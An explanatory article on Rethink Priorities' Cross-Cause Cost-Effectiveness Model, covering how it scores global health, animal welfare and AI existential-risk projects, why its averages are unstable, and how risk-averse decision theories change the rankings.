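# Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model and How It Values Work on AI Risk

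## What the model is and how it scores an intervention

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) is a web tool that estimates how much good a donor does by spending $1,000 on global health, farmed animal welfare, or reducing the risk of human extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities released it in November 2023, mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find which ways of helping others do the most good with limited money. Derek Shiller wrote the accompanying overview. He designed and programmed the CCM with Bernardo Baron, Chase Carter, Agustín Covarrubias, Marcus Davis, Michael Dickens, Laura Duffy and Peter Wildeford.

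The model belongs to a series of reports from autumn 2023, "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (CURVE). Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck, who introduced the series for Rethink Priorities, meant it to question two common claims: that donors should set their priorities by maximizing expected value, and that anyone who does so has to put existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of any permanent loss of humanity's potential) ahead of every other cause.

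Expected value is an average over the possible outcomes of an action, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value. A grant with a 1% chance of sparing people 5,000 years of ill health has an expected value of 50 years, the same as a grant that spares them 50 years for certain. Someone who maximizes expected value would be indifferent between these grants, and also between either of them and a one-in-a-million chance of sparing people 50 million years. Existential risk comes to dominate in the same way, because if humanity lasts another million years, future people will so outnumber the living that a tiny chance of securing their existence can outweigh a certain benefit today.

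Fischer and Clatterbuck doubted both claims. Maximizing expected value can commit a donor to projects that are very unlikely to succeed, and the case for reducing existential risk depends on assumptions about the distant future that nobody can hold with much confidence. Earlier reports in the series addressed each doubt separately. The third and last part includes the CCM, which lets readers enter their own assumptions and see what follows.

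### The unit of benefit

The model uses a single unit from public health, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), to compare the benefits of interventions as different as a malaria programme and a campaign against battery cages. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Each year of illness counts in proportion to the condition's disability weight. Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* explains that these weights run from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death and come from surveys about how badly different conditions affect people's lives. Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 add up to two DALYs, as does a death two years too early. The model also converts animal suffering and the years of human life that a catastrophe would cut off into DALYs.

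### From input to output

A user starts from a list of parameters, such as the project's cost, its chance of success, and the number of people or animals it reaches. For each parameter, the user can keep the default or enter a distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. To enter one, the user chooses a type of distribution and gives a confidence interval, and can also set outer bounds. The team had planned to supply fairly authoritative defaults, but its members could not agree on them, and it ended up advising users to put very little trust in them.

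The tool then draws 150,000 values at random from each distribution. The draws are independent, so a high value for one parameter does not make a high value for another more likely. Each set of draws describes one way the world might be, and the tool computes a result for each set. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, uses the spread of these results to estimate the answer instead of solving for it with algebra.

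One commenter on the overview asked why the team needed simulation, since the result is essentially a product of several random quantities and its distribution could be calculated directly. Rethink Priorities answered that direct calculation works only until someone adds a feature it cannot handle, and the team did not want to restrict the model at the outset. Dickens had the same thought as the commenter during development, but general numerical methods take a lot of work to build and the team lacked the capacity. He wrote some in his spare time after the launch. By then, much of the CCM's code was written on the assumption that every distribution was a list of random samples, so switching to his methods would have taken a long time.

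Besides having uncertain parameters, a project can fail. Suppose a campaign would avert 10 DALYs per $1,000 if it succeeded, and has a 30% chance of failing. The CCM decides at random in each run whether the campaign succeeds, so the result is 10 DALYs in about 70% of runs and zero in the rest, rather than the average of 7 in every run. Some projects can also backfire, causing the harm they were meant to prevent, and the result in those runs is negative.

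Both methods give the same average, 7, but a flat discount makes every run look like a modest success and hides the possibility of wasting the whole grant. That possibility matters to donors who dislike risk, though not to those who maximize expected value, and the CURVE series set out to take risk-averse donors seriously. The other method shows the possibility of failure but adds random noise to the average, which becomes severe for projects on existential risk.

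At the end, the tool reports the average number of DALYs averted per $1,000, along with the spread. Charities and funders more often quote the inverse, dollars per DALY, and the first version of the CCM displayed both. But cost per DALY does not suit a simulation in which many runs achieve nothing. If a $1,000 grant averts 10 DALYs in half the runs and none in the other half, it averts 5 DALYs on average. Its cost per DALY is $100 in the successful runs and infinite in the others, so the average cost per DALY is infinite. A run that does harm has a negative cost per DALY, which makes it look more cost-effective than a run that does good.

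Showing both units also caused confusion. A user noticed that the tool gave cash transfers a median cost of $1.54 per DALY, while 90% of the simulations fell between $406 and $889. The team thought the page had probably displayed the median number of DALYs per $1,000 under the wrong label, and planned to drop the cost figure altogether.

Even in the right unit, the average should be interpreted with care. Rethink Priorities found that rare combinations of extreme values could account for much of the expected value of projects far less speculative than work on existential risk. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on the tool's charts. The average can therefore change a good deal depending on where a user cuts off a distribution, and that choice is often close to a guess.

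### Global health

The sub-model for global health is the simplest because it uses cost-effectiveness estimates from outside sources, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, instead of modeling a charity's work. The team judged that it could not produce more reliable estimates itself. These estimates are single numbers, so the team represented its own uncertainty by putting a distribution around each. The results serve mostly as benchmarks for the other causes.

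On the default settings, giving cash directly to poor households averts an average of about 2 DALYs per $1,000. The "GiveWell bar", the minimum a programme must reach before GiveWell will direct money to it, is about 21. GiveWell changes the bar from time to time, and gives the example of funding only grants at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. It also advises readers not to take such estimates literally.

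A commenter objected that the CCM's cost-effectiveness figure for cash transfers, 2 DALYs per $1,000, was too high. Rethink Priorities had previously inferred from GiveWell's numbers that cash transfers cost $836 per DALY, or 1.20 DALYs per $1,000. That central estimate was at the pessimistic end of the CCM's range. Rounding explains part of the gap, since the CCM's average cost of about $610 per DALY works out to 1.6 DALYs per $1,000. The team replied that it had not deliberately re-evaluated cash transfers, that the numbers might be dated, and that users should treat them as accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude.

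In this reply, the team concedes more than the objection asked for. The team would vouch for the cash number only to within a factor of ten, but the tool's 90% range for cash spans a factor of about two, so the displayed range understates the team's own doubt. The gap between cash transfers and the GiveWell bar is also about a factor of ten. The bar ranks above cash because GiveWell defines it as a multiple of cash, and the simulation adds little to that.

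### Animal welfare

For farmed animals the CCM does some modelling of its own. On average, the benefit of a project is a product:

animals in the farmed population × share the project reaches × suffering relieved per animal × years the change lasts × probability that the species is sentient × welfare range

Dividing by the cost gives a figure per $1,000. The last two factors convert animal suffering into human DALYs. Nothing can go well or badly for an animal that is not sentient. A sentient animal's welfare range is how much better or worse its life can go, as a fraction of a human's range. The defaults come from Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which estimated these ranges from traits that might track the intensity of experience. One such trait is the change in heart rate in response to painful heat, which is about twice as large in humans as in chickens.

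The user enters suffering as a length of time, and the tool treats all of it as equally intense. To represent worse pain, the user enters a longer time, so an hour of agony might count as weeks. This makes the inputs hard to check by eye. One user pointed out that the default for shrimp slaughter amounted to a tiny fraction of a second. The team traced this to a faulty conversion from years to hours and corrected the range to between half a minute and 37 minutes. The same user had also noted that Rethink Priorities elsewhere put the pain of slaughter in ice slurry at the equivalent of about three hours of disabling pain. The team did not know why its figure was lower and said it would have to look into it.

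Campaigns to move hens out of cages score far above the other animal projects on the default settings. According to the team, caged hens suffer for most of their lives, whereas slaughter is over quickly. For these campaigns, the tool uses a ready-made estimate of the suffering that a given amount of money prevents, instead of having the user enter each factor separately. One commenter complained that this hid most of the interesting steps.

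*Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, an outside replication whose author discussed the calculation at length with Shiller, sets out those steps with single numbers in place of distributions. It follows an estimate that Duffy made for Rethink Priorities, which shares nearly all its sources and assumptions with the CCM:

- A 2019 report on past campaigns found that each dollar moved about 42 hens out of cages. Duffy expected future campaigns to do worse by 20% to 60%, and a 40% cut leaves about 25 hens per dollar.
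- A caged hen spends 323 hours of her laying life in distress because she has no nest, against 16 hours for a cage-free hen. Duffy counted a year of such "disabling" pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, so the 307 hours saved are worth between 0.07 and 0.35. With other kinds of pain included, the total is about 0.24 chicken-DALYs per hen.
- Multiplying these gives about 6,000 chicken-DALYs per $1,000. Rethink Priorities' weight for chickens, 0.332 after allowing for a chance of about 80% that they are sentient, turns this into roughly 2,000 human-equivalent DALYs.

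That is about 100 times the figure for a leading malaria charity. Duffy's report estimated about 60 times, and the CCM's default chicken campaign comes out at only 35 times the GiveWell bar. The replication attributes the difference from Duffy's estimate to the length of a hen's laying period. Duffy used 1.6 years for caged hens and 1.2 for cage-free hens, while the pain data assumed about one year for both, so her model spread the caged hens' suffering over too long a time. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that caged hens do tend to be kept longer and called the choice conservative, but could not say whether Duffy had made it on purpose. The team member added that cage-free farms need about 5% more hens to produce the same number of eggs. The replication does not explain the CCM's figure of 35, but suggests that the default inputs may be wrong.

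The weight given to a chicken matters far more than these disputes, which are about factors of two or three. Weighting animals by their number of neurons lowers the replication's estimate from about 2,000 DALYs per $1,000 to 17, slightly below the estimate for the malaria charity. Rethink Priorities has argued against neuron counts, but its own weights also rest on the contestable premises that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters to welfare and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. A user who rejects these premises can change the welfare range, which may change how hens rank against people.

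### Research projects

A separate module estimates the value of research that might improve spending on global health or animal welfare. Such research helps only if it finds a better use for money and a funder then acts on the finding. The user enters how effective the present use of the money is, how effective the improved use would be, the chances of finding the improvement and of getting a funder to adopt it, and how much money would move. The tool subtracts from the benefit what the research budget could have achieved if someone had spent it on interventions.

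Suppose a study costs $50,000 and might show a funder how to avert a DALY for $48 instead of $50. If the funder moves $10 million, the improvement averts about 8,300 extra DALYs. With a 20% chance that the study succeeds and an 80% chance that the funder listens, the expected gain is about 1,330. The $50,000 would have averted 1,000 DALYs at the old rate, so the net gain is about 330. If the funder moved only $5 million, the expected gain would be about 670 DALYs, less than the $50,000 would have averted at the old rate. One commenter asked how anyone could know such inputs for a real project. The team answered that an earlier version had used a standard percentage improvement, such as 10%, and that those percentages probably came from experience with similar projects. Rethink Priorities built the module to help choose among its own possible studies, so its staff would have to supply these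 guesses.

In its overview, Rethink Priorities calls the CCM "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons" and asks users to weigh its results together with other evidence. The sub-models cover only projects that are fairly easy to quantify. The animal model, for instance, leaves out campaigns to promote vegetarianism because they reduce suffering only indirectly. A distribution can also falsely seem to capture the user's uncertainty when someone has more or less made up its shape.

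## How the model values work on AI risk

The CCM's sub-model for projects on AI and other threats to humanity counts the years of human life that a project adds or destroys. Rethink Priorities put more work into this sub-model than into those for health and animals. It covers human extinction and smaller catastrophes, which kill many people but leave survivors.

### From yearly risk to years of life

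The user divides the future into risk eras and gives each one a fixed yearly probability of extinction. If that probability is r, the chance that humanity survives n years of the era is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The tool calculates the chance of surviving several eras by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. If the risk is 0.2% a year for the next century and 0.01% a year for the 900 years after it, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the century and a 91% chance of surviving the rest. Its chance of surviving the whole millennium is therefore 75%.

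A successful project lowers the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades and has no effect after that. If a project cut the 0.2% yearly risk by a hundredth, to 0.198%, for 20 years, it would raise the chance of surviving those years from 96.075% to 96.114%, or by about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

In each run, the tool randomly selects whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, and whether disaster strikes. In most runs the project's value is zero, because humanity avoids disaster in the coming decades with or without it, or because disaster strikes despite it. In the rare runs where the project determines the outcome, the tool counts all the years that people go on to live as its benefit or, if it backfired, the loss of those years as its harm.

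By default, the model stops counting in the year 3023 and assumes that the Earth's capacity limits the population until then. The team disagreed about this cutoff and settled on a thousand years as a compromise. Michael St Jules, who commented on the overview, thought this was far too short for someone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for a "common-sense" case about the next few generations. The team granted that a shorter default might suit the common-sense case better.

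The cutoff helps to explain why a project on natural disasters scores nearly as high as projects on AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend). Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, ran the default projects and got 1,718 DALYs per $1,000 for a small misalignment project, 1,611 for a misalignment "megaproject", and 1,558 for a small project on natural disasters. The chicken campaigns scored 714. Grilo took the near-tie as a reason to distrust the defaults, since the risk that a natural disaster will kill everyone is arguably tiny. Shiller replied that much of the value of work on natural disasters and pandemics, at least over a thousand years, comes from preventing smaller catastrophes. The near-tie therefore depends on the cutoff, because a longer horizon adds a great deal of value to preventing extinction and little to preventing a disaster that humanity would have survived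 anyway.

### What the default AI projects achieve

In the tool's description, the small misalignment project "reduces absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055". Read as an absolute cut, this is between 0.01 and 0.55 basis points. The wording is ambiguous, however, because "factor" suggests a proportional cut, and Rethink Priorities elsewhere describes the effect as a proportional reduction of yearly risk. If the starting risk is 10%, a cut of 0.05 is five percentage points if absolute and half a percentage point if proportional.

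The defaults for the megaproject are also hard to reconcile. Nuño Sempere thought they were far too pessimistic. He gave the project's cost as $8 billion to $20 billion and its chance of success as 3%, and estimated that it would lower existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. Mo Putera corrected the chance of success to 1.9%, because the project has a 2.7% chance of having any effect and only 70% of the effects are good. The other 0.8% is the chance of backfire, which Sempere's calculation had left out.

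If the 0.6% means percentage points, a success would have to remove some 20 to 30 points of risk. But the range Grilo quoted from the tool for the cut from a successful project, which he did not name, was 0.001 to 0.05, or five points at most. The tool's output fits Sempere's estimate better. At 1,611 DALYs per $1,000, a budget of $14 billion averts about 23 billion DALYs. Ten billion people living for a thousand years would have 10 trillion years of life, so the project must lower the risk of losing those years by about 0.2 points. Subtracting backfires of the same size from Sempere's figure gives 0.2 to 0.3 points. This rough check ignores smaller catastrophes and any later extinction, but it suggests that the range Grilo quoted is for another project or measures something else.

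Sempere complained that $8 billion ought to achieve more. Shiller answered that the team was "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". If alignment is very hard, no sum may be enough, and if it is easy, someone will solve it without the grant. If it is moderately hard, there is still the political task of getting developers to adopt the solution. Shiller conceded that a few billion dollars would probably have some effect, so the model should perhaps give the project a higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance of that effect being good. The team also accepted St Jules's point that it was strange for the megaproject to be more likely than the small project to achieve nothing.

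The default is not low by the standards of the field. According to Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, surveyed researchers who study existential risk typically estimate that an effective project reduces the risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The megaproject's reduction of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points works out to 1 to 4 basis points per $1 billion. The many zeroes in the small project's range, to which Sempere also objected, may mostly reflect a small budget. At 1 basis point per $1 billion, the reductions in that range would cost $10 million to $550 million.

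### Why the distant future dominates

If the user moves the cutoff far beyond 3023, the tool shows more settings for the speed at which humans settle space, the density of stars and the number of people per star. In the sub-model, humans spread beyond the solar system at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled region is a growing sphere.

A simplified version shows what follows from this. Let settlement begin now at speed v, and let D be the number of people in each unit of settled volume. After t years the population is

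D × (4/3)π × (vt)³

Adding up the population over every year until humanity dies out at time T gives the total years of life:

D × (π/3) × v³ × T⁴

Doubling the number of people per star doubles this total, while doubling the speed multiplies it by 8 and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. Rethink Priorities likewise found that speed and the date of extinction matter most, and that the value of an individual life makes little difference.

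Nobody knows T. If the yearly risk stays at r forever, the expected total is proportional to v³/r⁴, so a risk ten times lower makes the future 10,000 times as valuable. If a user is 99% sure of one level of risk and gives a 1% chance to a level ten times lower, about 99% of the expected value comes from the lower level. Small chances of high speeds have a similar effect. The team concluded that its high averages "reflect the fact that we can't rule out certain scenarios", which is a weaker reason to make a grant than evidence that those scenarios will happen.

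### Why the average does not settle

Once the user allows a long future, 150,000 runs are too few to give a stable average for a project. The average changes between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, and Rethink Priorities found that it stabilizes only after billions of runs.

Dan Keys, another commenter, suggested why. Suppose the project decides whether humanity survives in 1 run out of 100,000. A set of 150,000 runs will contain 1.5 decisive ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Decisive runs are about this rare for the small misalignment project. Even if it always succeeded, with its default effect on absolute risk it would decide between 0.15 and 8 runs in 150,000 on average.

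Backfire can also change the sign of the estimate. Decisive runs differ so much in value that the largest one usually outweighs all the others and determines the sign of the average. If 30% of decisive runs backfire, the megaproject's default share, the user in this example will see no effect on extinction in 22% of attempts, a benefit in 54% and a net harm in 23%, all with the same inputs.

A commenter called Oscar ran into the problem with a small project on biological risks. He set the speed of settlement to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the late risk to one in 100 million a year. The score never rose much above 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The team attributed this to his runs, which included some smaller catastrophes but no extinctions, so the vast future he had set was never counted. When the team raised the probability of extinction, the results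 became very large.

The obvious remedy is more runs. A billion of them would contain about 10,000 decisive ones in Keys's example, and the team planned an update that would let users draw that many, once it had made the code efficient enough. Keys proposed splitting the calculation instead. If a project's direction has no bearing on how good the future would be, then

average benefit = (chance of averting extinction − chance of causing it) × average value of the future at stake

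The two chances don't require a large simulation, so all 150,000 runs can go towards estimating the last term. The split also shows that the changes of sign come from sampling error. On these assumptions, a project that is more likely to avert extinction than to cause it has a positive expected value, even when the tool displays a negative one. The size of the average remains uncertain because it still depends on a few extreme futures.

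Dickens's analytic and numerical code would go further by avoiding random samples wherever possible, though he had not tried running the CCM on it. The team kept simulation partly for flexibility and partly because it expected that it would be hard to calculate directly how the time until extinction divides among the risk eras, with and without the project, and to separate extinctions from smaller catastrophes. Oscar thought the eras were manageable, and he is probably right about them, since the probability of surviving each one is just (1 − r)ⁿ. Meanwhile, the team was adding direct methods where it could.

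None of these remedies helps if the parameters depend on one another. Rethink Priorities warned that the expected value of this work could be "massively negative" if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity settles space quickly. Suppose that half of all possible futures have twice the speed of settlement, and so 8 times the value. Suppose also that projects never backfire in the slow futures but backfire 60% of the time in the fast ones. The overall rate is still 30%, but the average benefit is (1 − 0.2 × 8)/2, or −0.3. Because the tool draws each parameter independently, it would report a positive value however many runs it made.

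### The size of the future

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the sub-model leaves out most of what is at stake. He expected sources other than biological humans to produce more than 10²⁰ times as much value as biological humans, and suggested treating survival as worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives. He feared that if Rethink Priorities used the tool to choose its own research, it would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. He later said the true ratio was smaller, mostly because work on health and animals also has long-run effects.

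The team agreed that the model underestimates the far future, but pointed out that users can enter near-light speeds, settle every brown dwarf and put a quintillion minds around each star, although they can only model cubic population growth. Shiller also questioned how much the exact size matters, because once the future is very large, work on extinction risk has an enormous expected return. The choice then depends on how the user feels about long odds, and a still larger future does not improve those odds. This reply is fair on the default figures, since misalignment work already scores above the chicken campaigns at the thousand-year cutoff. But it scores only about twice as high, and a modest change to other inputs could reverse the ranking.

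Stein-Perlman's number depends on the "time of perils", the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will be very low once humanity gets through the present period. If risk stays high instead, preventing one catastrophe is less valuable because people remain exposed to the next. In the model by Arvo Muñoz Morán that Clatterbuck presented, the future is 110 million times as valuable with a time of perils followed by cubic growth as it is with constant risk and constant growth.

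Grilo doubted that anyone could justify such a low risk. With a population of ten billion and lifespans of a hundred years, it would take 10⁶⁰ centuries to reach 10⁷⁰ lives, so the risk per century would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁰. A growing population would get there in fewer centuries, but the risk would still have to be extraordinarily low. Stein-Perlman answered that he thought the risk would very likely be practically zero after the dangerous period, and that even a fairly low chance of 10⁷⁰ lives is worth nearly as much as 10⁷⁰ lives.

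Grilo thought this mixed up "fairly low" with "astronomically low". On one common curve for extreme quantities, a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, the probability density at 10⁷⁰ lives is 10⁻⁴⁰ of the density at 10⁵⁰. But his comparison of densities understates the larger future's importance on that curve, because the order of magnitude around 10⁷⁰ contains 10²⁰ times as many values as the one around 10⁵⁰. The chance of landing in it is therefore lower by a factor of only 10²⁰, and the value is higher by the same factor, so the two futures contribute equally to the expected value. The larger future hardly counts if the curve is slightly steeper and dominates if it is slightly flatter, and no data exist that could settle the slope.

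A reply to the forum post *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* argues that richer and smarter societies will spend more on not dying, and will reduce existential risk until further safety costs more than it is worth. This is a reason to expect the risk to fall, but not to anything like 10⁻⁶⁰. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard models of population dynamics to challenge the view that giving future generations equal weight makes extinction risk the top priority.

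Many forecasts from late 2026 put very capable AI within a few years. A user who accepts those forecasts would have to place most of the risk from AI in a short first era. A 10% chance of extinction spread over five years is 2.1% a year, compared with 0.1% a year over a century. A project that took ten years to have an effect would be too late to reduce the risk in a five-year era.

### Lasting effects and losses other than extinction

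One commenter objected that some projects could change the risk for far longer than a few decades, for example by helping to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and acts as they intend. Shiller suggested setting the risk very low after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to an eventual discovery. This works if someone would have built such a system anyway, but it does not capture a project that determines whether anyone ever does, or what kind of future follows. Shiller acknowledged that the tool leaves out such "trajectory changes" although they may matter hugely. The omission is serious because Clatterbuck reported that how long a project's effect lasts strongly affects its value, though with diminishing returns. For example, a law that Congress overturns after five years is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for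 a century.

Grilo and others also complained that the tool uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. The team replied that it distinguishes extinction from smaller catastrophes but does not model other outcomes as bad as extinction. For AI, those other outcomes may be most of the danger. In the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt put total existential risk at perhaps 30%, and the chance that nobody of any kind is left to use the universe's resources at perhaps 0.1%. He thought the main question was who would end up in control.

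The sub-model assigns no value to preventing an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. It treats human extinction as a total loss even if benevolent AI successors survive and do more good than humans would have done, which Grilo thought possible. A user who worries about takeover can add its probability to the probability of extinction, but the tool will then count the survivors as dead.

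## How aversion to risk changes the ranking

A misalignment project gets nearly all of its average score from a few decisive runs, and many donors would hesitate to act on such a number. Laura Duffy tried to make that hesitation precise in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Rethink Priorities published in October 2023. She opens with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but a donor who takes it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

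Duffy distinguished three kinds of risk aversion. Some donors want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction or immense suffering among billions of animals. Others want to avoid the risk that their own money achieves nothing or does harm. Still others have ambiguity aversion, which means they distrust bets with unknown probabilities.

These attitudes can lead to opposite recommendations. Clatterbuck found that a donor who fears the worst states should give to shrimp even without being sure that shrimp are sentient, because it would be so bad if they were, while a donor who wants to make a difference should help humans. Donors who fear the worst also seem to have reason to fund work on preventing extinction, though Clatterbuck added that a long future under a miserable AI dictatorship could be worse than extinction. A project that might backfire can also make the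 worst case more likely.

### The formulas

For donors who want to avoid the worst, Duffy used risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. Then

REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

P₂ is the probability of getting v₂ or better, and P₃ is the probability of getting v₃ or better. The function r turns each probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, r(P) is smaller than P when P is between 0 and 1, so each improvement on the worst outcome gets a weight smaller than its probability.

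In Duffy's version, the outcomes are eight possible states of the world, defined by whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. A project's score is the REU with the project minus the REU without it.

Duffy and Clatterbuck adapted this into difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU). The formula stays the same, but each v is now the change the project makes, so doing nothing always scores zero.

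Weighted-linear utility (WLU), which Duffy took from Bottomley and Williamson, attaches weights to values instead of probabilities:

WLU = E[w·v] / E[w]

E stands for the average over outcomes, and the weight w is larger for worse outcomes. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of averting 100 DALYs, a 20% chance of causing 100, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is +10. With weights of ½ for the gain, 1 for no effect and 2 for the loss, its WLU is (15 − 40)/1.05, or about −24. Dividing by E[w], which is 1.05 here, ensures that an outcome that is certain keeps its own value. The weight on the worst outcome depends only on its probability under DMREU, but under WLU it also grows with the size of the harm.

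With DMREU and WLU, Duffy gave an existential-risk project credit only in the cases where it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Her fourth measure, expected difference made (EDM), gives credit for lowering the probability. Since nobody knows how large the reduction is, Duffy computed many estimates of its value and combined them with extra weight on the worst. In general form, with the estimates d₁ to dₙ running from worst to best,

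EDM = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one estimate to the next. Equal weights mean no ambiguity aversion. Duffy also combined her REU estimates in this way, because they varied so much with the inputs.

### What "moderate" aversion means

The results depend on how strongly r shrinks small probabilities. Duffy set the "moderate" level using her own intuition and a Twitter poll, as she told a reader of the overview by Rethink Priorities (2023). The poll offered a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a bet that could save 1,000. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the bet only if its chance of success was above 5%, and Duffy adopted that threshold. Someone who maximizes expected value would take the bet at any chance above 1%.

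A person who is indifferent at 5% has r(0.05) × 1,000 = 10, so r(0.05) = 0.01. This fixes one point on the curve. If r is a power function, r(P) = Pᵃ, then

a = ln 0.01 / ln 0.05 ≈ 1.54

One of Duffy's results fits this form. She modelled a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Low to moderate difference-making aversion cut the campaign's relative value by at least half. With a = 1.54, a probability of 24% gets a weight of 11%, a cut of just over half.

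Now take a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an equally large one. Let the catastrophe cost 10 trillion years of life. The expected value is

(0.00001 − 0.000001) × 10 trillion = +90 million years

For DMREU, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 trillion years, the middle one is no effect, and the best is a gain of 10 trillion:

DMREU = 10 trillion × [−1 + r(0.999999) + r(0.00001)] ≈ −15 million years

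The chance of success shrinks from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50 million, while the chance of causing the catastrophe counts for about 1.5 times as much as before. If the project could not backfire, its score would be positive, but only about 200,000 years. To break even, the project would need a chance of success about 750 times its chance of backfire.

By default, the CCM assumes that 70% of a megaproject's effects are good and 30% are bad, and that all are equally large. Under these assumptions, a project needs about a 60% chance of determining humanity's fate before its DMREU turns positive, and no grant comes near that.

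A poll on one researcher's account is weak evidence of how risk-averse donors are, but the exact level of aversion matters less than one might expect. In the example above, the score turns negative once the donor demands a chance of about 2% in the bet on 1,000 lives. Duffy found that at 3%, DMREU already rules out every existential-risk project she considered.

### Duffy's two studies

In her first study, Duffy modelled two kinds of existential-risk project. The "risky" kind has a larger expected effect than the "conservative" kind, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to have a bad one. Each kind has a long version, whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, and a short version, whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years.

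Rethink Priorities' published scores are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 risk-weighted units of benefit, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000. The units differ between theories, so the scores are best compared down each column.

| Project | Expected value | DMREU, moderate | WLU, moderate | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | REU, moderate | REU, moderate, with higher ambiguity aversion |
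|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, long | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
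| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under moderate DMREU, the long risky project goes from first place to last, cage-free campaigns lose about one order of magnitude, and the malaria charity stays where it was. Cage-free campaigns turn negative in one test, at the highest level of WLU aversion, because a small chance of great harm outweighs the good they do in nearly all the other runs.

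The long conservative project scores −3 under DMREU and 4 under EDM, so a donor who wants to make a difference has to decide what counts as one. DMREU credits only averted catastrophes, which a reader of the study thought made no sense because nobody will ever know whether a grant averted one. But DMREU uses probabilities that the donor estimates beforehand, and nobody has to check them afterwards. Duffy herself raised a better reason for doubt, which is that neither measure handles the case where a project is a necessary part of a series that together averts a catastrophe. Much of the work on AI safety is probably like this.

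The table scores general types of project, so it does not show which particular AI projects are risky in Duffy's sense. Clatterbuck tentatively sorted some of them, warning that this was speculation. In her view, governance and evaluations of AI systems look fairly safe under all three attitudes. A pause in AI development is riskier, because malicious developers might get ahead in the meantime. Building more agentic AI may have a high expected value but looks bad under most kinds of risk aversion. This sorting depends on the chance of backfire, which is about as hard to estimate for governance as for anything else that works through politics.

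In her second study, Duffy asked whether existential-risk work looks good only if the distant future is counted. She counted only the next 120 to 180 years, assumed a population and quality of life close to today's, and ignored the value of any animals that would be lost. She used twelve scenarios for what a $100 million project might achieve. In each, the project has a 20% or 90% chance of having any effect, an effect has a 55% or 90% chance of being good, and a successful project reduces risk by between 0.5 and 1,000 basis points per $1 billion.

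A project that reduces extinction risk by an average of about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. As a rough calculation, eight billion people living for 150 years live 1.2 trillion years in total, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million years. At $1 billion, that is 180 years per $1,000, compared with about 19 DALYs averted by spending the same amount on nets.

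On the same arithmetic, the CCM's megaproject, at 1 to 4 basis points per $1 billion, would be 6 to 25 times as cost-effective as the nets, without counting any benefits in the far future. It would still be less cost-effective than cage-free campaigns for hens, which avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 in this study. Matching them would take more than 9 basis points per $1 billion, close to the top of the range that researchers typically estimate. If a hen's welfare range is only 1% to 4% of a human's, the campaigns avert 73 DALYs per $1,000, and less than one basis point per $1 billion would match them.

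Risk aversion again favors dependable projects. When 45% of a project's effects are bad, slight DMREU or WLU aversion makes it worse than doing nothing. When 90% are good, the project remains better than doing nothing under low to moderate aversion, although even low aversion brings most of the plausible ones within a factor of ten of the nets. Under EDM with the higher ambiguity aversion, only two of the plausible scenarios beat the nets. Both have an 81% chance of reducing risk, and they reduce it by an average of 3.2 and 7.2 basis points per $1 billion.

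These assumptions are generous to existential-risk work. Even the least reliable scenario has a 20% chance of affecting the risk, compared with 2.7% for the CCM's far more expensive megaproject. In every scenario, a backfire also does less harm than a success does good.

### What the web tool shows

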